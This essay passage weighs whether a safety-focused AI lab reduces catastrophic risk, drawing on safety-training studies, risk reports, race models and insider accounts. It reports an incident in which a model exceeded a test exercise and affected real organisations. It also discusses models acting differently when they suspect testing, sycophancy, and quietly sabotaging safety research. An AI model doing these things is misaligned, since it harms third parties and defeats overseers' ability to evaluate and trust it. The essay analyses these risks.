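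Safety training had a different drawback in reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Huang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Tax*, took an existing 32-billion-parameter reasoning model and trained it further on 1,000 harmful questions paired with refusals. One set of refusals followed a short, fixed line of thought, and the other came with long reasoning. They measured the model's accuracy on three tests of mathematics and science, and the share of new harmful questions it answered harmfully.

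| Training | Average accuracy | Harmful answers |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Original model, before reasoning training | 40.8% | 16.7% |
| Reasoning training only | 63.4% | 60.4% |
| Reasoning training, then short refusals | 32.5% | 0.8% |
| Reasoning training, then reasoned refusals | 56.3% | 30.8% |

The short refusals made the model very safe but lowered its accuracy by more than reasoning training had raised it. The reasoned refusals lowered accuracy by about seven points, and the model still gave harmful answers to nearly a third of harmful questions. On another model, LIMO, the reasoned refusals lowered accuracy on the science test by eight points and did not reduce harmful answers.

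The second row of the table also counts against Mann's view that work on one goal helps with the other. Training the model to reason better more than tripled its harmful answers.

These results come from a crude method. The short-refusal training took ten minutes on eight chips and included no reasoning problems, so nothing in it reinforced what the model had learned before. A careful developer would mix reasoning problems into the refusal training. A survey of later work, *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models* (2025), found that better methods had reduced the loss of reasoning ability but not eliminated it.

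Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, set out to remove it. At each step of training, they work out the change to the model's parameters that would most improve safety, *s*, and the change that would most improve reasoning, *r*. If the product *s·r* is negative, the two changes conflict. They then replace *s* with

*s* − (*s·r* / *r·r*) *r*,

which takes out the part of *s* that works against *r*. For small steps, the safety update then no longer lowers reasoning performance. The price is that a severe conflict leaves little of *s*, and the model learns less about safety from that step, so the researchers also pick reasoning problems that conflict with it as little as possible. On models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters, the method improved safety and reduced over-refusal without loss of general reasoning.

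Safety training could still weaken reasoning slightly despite that result. The method gives the model extra practice at reasoning, so a model that only keeps its old score may be weaker than one that got the practice without the safety training. Even so, the loss on reasoning tests now looks mostly like an engineering problem. Refusals in biology are harder to fix through engineering, because the same knowledge can be useful to both a vaccine researcher and an attacker.

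### Would customers choose the safer model?

Mann says that Claude is "one of the least sycophantic models", meaning it is less likely than most to flatter users or agree with their mistakes. He credits alignment work, which he contrasts with chasing user engagement. Weeks later, in August 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI published the results of tests they had run on each other's public models. Anthropic found some sycophancy in every model it tested, including its own, except OpenAI's o3. This gives Mann's claim little support, though it doesn't show how Claude compared with the other models, and newer models have since replaced all those tested.

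It is also unclear whether users want a model that contradicts them. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering, and said it had focused too much on short-term user feedback. Users had rewarded flattery in individual replies but objected once they saw the resulting model, so their preference depended on when and how OpenAI asked.

Sales figures can't show how much safety attracts customers, because Claude also differs from its competitors in ability and price. But customers have reason to buy safety when they would bear the harm themselves. A company that gives an agent its passwords wants protection from hijackers, and one that uses a model to write software wants to know when the software doesn't work. A filter against biological weapons mainly protects strangers, and a laboratory that uses a model to design proteins gains very little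 from it. Mann's example of agents that control computers is a favourable case for his argument, because the customer bears the harm if an agent is hijacked.

### Good character and catastrophic risk

Anthropic has published several assessments of the risk that its models could cause a catastrophe by acting on aims of their own. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025), in *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report*, judged the risk from the models of summer 2025 "very low, but not fully negligible". In its August 2026 *Risk Report*, Anthropic again found the risk low. These findings are consistent with character training working as Mann hopes, but also with the models being too weak to do much damage.

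METR's review supports the second explanation. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities, not because of safeguards or alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Their review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could have vetoed the review but made no redactions.

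If the models are safe because they are weak, their good behaviour is little evidence of how the stronger models Mann plans to build will behave. Anthropic lists as a limitation of its assessment that models may recognise tests more often than it believes. A model that behaves well because it suspects a test would look the same as one with a good character.

Models' behaviour outside ordinary conversation is less reassuring. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that Claude Mythos 5, running without its usual cybersecurity safeguards, went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organisations in nine of 43 test runs by the UK AI Security Institute.

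A model with ethical doubts about a piece of safety research, such as teaching another model to deceive, could also cause trouble if it quietly did the work badly, because its overseers couldn't rely on it. A person who openly refused the same work might deserve admiration.

Experiments give good support only to the claim that safety measures reduce helpfulness very little, and chiefly for conversation, programming and, with careful training, reasoning. Customers probably prefer safety when they would suffer the harm themselves. The link between a pleasant character and a lower risk of catastrophe remains a hypothesis. Mann's argument can survive without full convexity, since a safety-focused lab only needs to keep up with its rivals despite its safety measures. Anthropic has done so while using filters and refusals. But stopping work on a model for a year would set a lab back much further,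 and experiments on classifiers or benchmark scores can't show that a lab could withstand such a delay.

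## Whether a safety-focused lab speeds up the race

Critics attack Mann's fifth premise more than any other. It holds that a safety-focused lab does more good than the racing it adds does harm. Models of technology races can't settle whether this is true, but they help identify the facts it depends on.

### Racing to the Precipice

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, imagine several teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a random capability between 0 and a maximum μ, and chooses a level of safety *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

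A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is the enmity between teams. At *e* = 0 it doesn't care which team wins, and at *e* = 1 it thinks a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

Suppose no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. If a team reduces its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth *se* more than losing to an equally careful rival, so the gain is ε*se*/μ. The cost is a greater risk of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway, which comes to ε/*n* with *n* teams. Teams stop cutting safety when the gain equals the cost, which gives

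*s* = μ / (*en*),

or complete safety if this is more than 1. With μ and *e* both equal to 1, the chance of disaster is 50% with two teams and 67% with three. Halving the enmity reduces these figures to zero and 33%.

More information makes the race more dangerous. With three teams at full enmity, the risk rises from 67% to 75% whether the teams know only their own capabilities or everyone's. Extra teams usually add danger too, except when each team knows only its own capability and capability matters much more than cutting corners. In that case only weak teams take risks, and a weak team is less likely to win against many others.

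This model leaves out most of what Mann relies on. All teams care equally about safety, and there are no governments to influence. A team's precautions help only if that team wins, whereas Mann expects rivals to learn from Anthropic's work. A safety method that rivals could copy would let them be safer without losing as much speed. Armstrong and colleagues mention shared discoveries only as a way to reduce enmity.

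But the result on enmity is awkward for Anthropic. The case for a separate lab assumes it matters a great deal who builds the technology, and in this model, teams that believe this take fewer precautions.

### When the lab breaks even

A simple calculation with invented numbers can include copying. Suppose the risk of disaster without the lab is 20%. With it, the lab leads a third of the time, at a risk of 10%. Rivals lead the rest of the time, at a risk of 25% because the race is faster. The total is

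(1/3 × 10%) + (2/3 × 25%) = 20%,

so the lab has made no difference. If rivals also copy its safeguards and their risk falls to 22%, the total is 18%.

More generally, let *p* be the chance that the lab leads, *a* the risk when it does, *b* the risk when a rival leads, and *r* the risk without the lab. The lab reduces the total risk if

*b* − *r* < (*p* / (1 − *p*)) × (*r* − *a*).

In the example, the right-hand side is 5 percentage points, which is the most that rivals' risk can rise before the lab does net harm. If the lab's own risk were 15% instead of 10%, the limit would be 2.5 points. A lab that leads only occasionally has to do nearly all its good by improving its rivals' safeguards, and this has to lower their risk more than hurrying them raises it.

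Anthropic can't easily show that *a* is low, since METR found Anthropic's risk report inadequate for confidently ruling out misalignment. If Anthropic leads more often, its rivals may also become less careful. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), participants who were behind were more likely to choose unsafe development. Participants also responded to what their opponent had just done. A laboratory game is weak evidence about large companies, but it is a reason not to treat *p* and *b* as independent.

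### Adding a third lab

The economist Gan (2026) presents a more detailed model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*. It covers the "takeoff" period, from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each lab chooses how much of its computing power to devote to making models more capable. Devoting more gets the lab through takeoff sooner and improves its chance of a commercial prize, but leaves less time for safety research. A catastrophe caused by any lab ruins them all.

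Each lab therefore gets the whole benefit of its own speed but bears only part of the danger. With *N* labs, a lab will accept another month of delay only if the month reduces the total hazard by at least

*Nr* + κ(*N* − 1)π.

Here *r* is the monthly discount rate (0.25%), κ measures how much an early arrival improves the odds of winning (0.075), and π is the prize's share of what the labs have at stake (0.5 with three labs). With three labs, the required reduction is about 8.3% a month. If one rule set the same pace for all three, a reduction of 0.25% would be enough.

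| Labs | Length of takeoff | Chance of catastrophe |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Two, racing | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three, racing | 18 months | 75% |
| Four or five, racing | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Three, under a common rule | 69 months | 6% |

Gan took the 75% from a scenario by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and fitted the model to it, so these figures are not forecasts. He also assumes that the number of labs doesn't affect the danger at a given pace, so all the extra danger in the table comes from a faster pace.

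A third lab adds 22 percentage points of risk. Gan doesn't ask how much good that lab would have to do to offset this, but his other results allow a rough estimate. With three labs, the risk would fall to 59% if safety research became 1.5 times as productive at every lab, and to 44% if it became twice as productive. Safety research would therefore have to become about 1.7 times as productive to bring the risk back to 53%, the level with two labs. If all three labs instead raised the share of computing they devote to safety from 5% to 25%, the risk would be 54%.

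That is a lot to ask of one company, though it may be possible if the company invents methods that everyone else adopts. It is difficult partly because the labs in Gan's model respond to better safety methods by racing faster, which cancels between a quarter and a third of the benefit.

Fudenberg and Koh (2026) are more hopeful in *Cooperating against Catastrophe*. They model two profit-seeking firms that watch each other and can change speed at any time, whereas Gan's labs each choose one pace and keep to it. When the danger is high enough, the firms can hold back without a government forcing them to. Faster progress in safety makes this restraint easier to sustain, although racing can remain a stable outcome.

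Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint is harder when firms can hide their latest capabilities for a time, because a firm can then build a larger lead before its rival responds. This seems to contradict the earlier finding that information is dangerous. The findings probably differ because the teams in *Racing to the Precipice* choose only once. They can use what they learn to cut corners, but not to reward a rival for slowing down.

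### Did the founders start it?

Remmelt Ellen, a critic who thinks nobody can control advanced AI well enough to keep it safe, begins his case with work done before Anthropic existed. Dario Amodei helped lead the OpenAI team that built GPT-2 and GPT-3. He and three other future founders of Anthropic also co-wrote a January 2020 paper on scaling laws, which relate a model's performance to its size, its training data and the computing power used. This history includes Mann, who worked on GPT-3.

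Ellen relies heavily on the journalist Karen Hao's history of OpenAI. By Hao's account, some researchers there wanted to increase model size gradually, but Amodei insisted on using all ten thousand chips of a new Microsoft supercomputer at once. GPT-3 then led DeepMind to put more resources into language models. Google's head of AI research wanted to pool the company's computing power to train one giant model, and researchers at Meta asked for similar resources, but neither company's leaders agreed until ChatGPT appeared in late 2022.

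Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic and is married to its president, has argued that if a careful lab stood aside, others would fill the gap. Hao's history makes that argument harder to apply to 2020. Google had invented the transformer, the design behind GPT-3, and trained large language models in 2021 and 2022, but it released no comparable chatbot until after ChatGPT. Ellen guesses that OpenAI brought a product like ChatGPT forward by at least a few years. Anyone who thinks others would have filled the gap quickly needs to explain Google's delay.

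Karnofsky's argument is much stronger for 2026, when several rich companies are already competing. Gan's results follow the same pattern. A third lab adds 22 points of risk, a fourth adds 6 and a fifth adds nothing, though the last figure is partly artificial because the labs have by then reached the model's limit on research spending. Anthropic's staying at the frontier now is therefore easier to defend than its founders' work at OpenAI, which sped up the race. That record is still a reason to be cautious when the same people judge that their next model will add little to the race.

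### The promise not to push the frontier

Mikhail Samin, another critic, argues that Anthropic's leaders gave early supporters the impression that it would not advance the frontier. Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and an early investor, understood this to be the company's policy. The pseudonymous writer Gwern came away from a conversation with Amodei in October 2022 thinking that Anthropic would train very strong models for research but release only second-best ones.

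Claude 1 and Claude 2 fitted that description. Claude 3 Opus, released in March 2024, did not, and Anthropic presented it as an advance on the state of the art. Some employees have said that holding back was a strategy at the time and never a commitment. The evidence for a promise is mostly people's memories of private conversations, so it is hard to say how firm any promise was. But the change in behaviour is clear, since Mann himself says Claude 3 Opus brought Anthropic to the frontier.

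In October 2026, Amodei replied to Nathan Calvin that a lab has far more influence at the frontier than behind it. This could justify changing a policy, but not failing to tell the people who had relied on the old one. According to Constantin (2026), in *I take responsibility*, Amodei also cited Anthropic's decision to turn away firms under Chinese control. Such choices are evidence that the company will give up revenue, but they don't show that doing so slows the field.

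A month later, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged that although a leading company can do more to raise other companies' standards, being ahead "also accelerates the field". As an example of this influence on standards, he wrote that when candidates choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and those companies almost always become more interested in the practice.

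In a footnote, Amodei concedes that the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that isn't leading. Recruits can prefer a company for its safety practices even if its models are a few months behind. The fifth premise depends on how much influence Anthropic would lose by staying slightly behind, compared with how much less pressure it would put on its rivals to speed up. Amodei believes Anthropic's record supports the strategy, but he doesn't estimate either effect.

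### Insiders who left

Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years training models at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote, "Neither company is acting responsibly" (quoted in Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*). He thought the safety work was inadequate for the pressure the companies were under, though he did not call it fake. He said researchers carry on despite the danger because they expect a competitor to move faster if they stop.

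Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that Coxon was right about the danger. He put the chance of AI killing everyone within a decade above 10%. He believed Anthropic was "trying its best", but said it had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. The lack of a plan makes the speed of the race more important, since researchers need time to find one.

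Joe Benton left Anthropic's safety team two weeks before he published his reasons in *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable* (Benton, 2026). He says that competition makes every frontier company, not just Anthropic, spend too little on safety. He thinks that merely holding progress at its current pace could be a win. He then joined METR, where he hoped to show that independent checks on the companies are possible.

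In October, Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning, called on people who put safety first to leave the frontier companies. Benton says his former colleagues see a dilemma. If they leave, less conscientious people may replace them, but if they stay, they may take part in enormous harm. The concern about replacement is Karnofsky's argument applied to one person's job. It is less convincing for a safety specialist with rare skills, because the company may struggle to find an equally good replacement. But losing that specialist would probably weaken safety work more than it slowed the development of new models.

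### How fast Anthropic is moving

The best direct evidence on speed is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) describes it in detail. METR's staff spent eleven weeks at the company, interviewed about fifteen employees, and examined internal data on benchmarks, computing, staffing and the use of AI. They concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

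METR's central estimate, on an index that combines many benchmarks, is that the pace has risen 1.9-fold (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give figures from 1.1 to 2.9. Including every developer's models lowers the figure to 1.4. METR suggests that the earlier figures for Anthropic may have been too low, or that Anthropic's models may be less tuned to benchmarks than others are. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration.

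METR tentatively guesses that AI itself accounts for about 80% of the current speed-up. This matters for Mann's argument because Claude Code came from his team, and Anthropic's engineers presumably use it to build the next Claude. So a product that pays for safety research probably also makes capabilities advance faster, apart from any effect on rivals. It may speed up safety research too, but METR's estimate covers only the models' capabilities.

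The estimate shows that Anthropic has not slowed down while warning about speed. It doesn't show that Anthropic has accelerated the whole industry, because other labs also have AI tools and might be moving just as fast if Anthropic had never existed.

Anthropic's scaling policy has an early-warning threshold for AI-accelerated research. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from its models as of mid-July was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. On 10 November, in an amendment to its share prospectus, Anthropic said it had now met the threshold. It based this on its expectations for future models and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models.

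### Asking for a slowdown while competing

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published a letter called "Pacing the Frontier". They warned that automated AI research could advance AI capabilities beyond anyone's ability to understand or control them, and that no company or country wants to slow down alone. They asked the US government to support international work on tools that would let the world "deliberately pace the frontier" of such research. Notebookcheck reported 1,293 signatures by 30 July. Mann signed the letter, as did Amodei, Jared Kaplan and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki.

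The Decoder describes the letter as a request for the ability to brake if that becomes necessary, and notes that the signatories disagree among themselves. Mann's signature doesn't commit him to slowing down now, because the letter includes no request for a pause. But someone who thought market competition would produce a safe pace by itself would be unlikely to sign it.

Amodei went further in September with a three-step plan. Companies would give outside evaluators access like an employee's, democratic governments and industry would jointly govern the pace of AI, and the United States would seek coordination with China while keeping its export controls. Anthropic committed to giving evaluators this access without waiting for anyone else. In November he outlined a law that would add limits on AI improving itself, including a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could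 help build the next one. He still opposes a general pause, which he considers neither feasible nor desirable.

The companies have so far agreed to something weaker. On 29 September, Anthropic and five others signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which provides for safety controls and audits. It has no penalties and no limit on speed, and Gan concludes that it would not slow the race in his model.

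One view is that a company can consistently call for a slowdown while competing at full speed. It can want a rule that binds everyone and still compete until there is one, just as a fishing fleet can ask for quotas and keep fishing. In Gan's model, if one of three labs cuts its research to the level a common rule would set, its rivals slow down only partly. The chance of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction the common rule would achieve. The lab would also lose nearly all its chance of winning the prize, and in practice most of the influence that Mann values. Benton points out that the companies would risk breaking antitrust law if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

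The other answer is that, on the same figures, stopping alone is hardly pointless. It would cut the chance of catastrophe by 18 percentage points, an enormous benefit even if a common rule would do far more. There is also a conflict of interest, because a slowdown may protect whoever is already ahead. Trent (2026), in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee*, calls the proposal a moat. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, argues that Anthropic's real plan is to race to the strongest AI it can control and then spend its lead on alignment research, but expects that lead to be less than a month.

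The position is logically consistent, but calling for a rule is much easier than obeying one. A better test is whether Anthropic helps make a common rule workable. If Fudenberg and Koh are right, that requires rivals or inspectors to see what each company has internally. Anthropic's record on this is mixed, because it gave METR access but then redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, saying that the details could accelerate other developers. That may well be true, and it is a good reason to have evaluators who can see the details without publishing them.

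Delay in making rules also matters more than it used to. If METR's central estimate is right, Anthropic now makes about as much progress during a year of negotiations over a rule as it would have made in nearly two years at its pace before October 2025.
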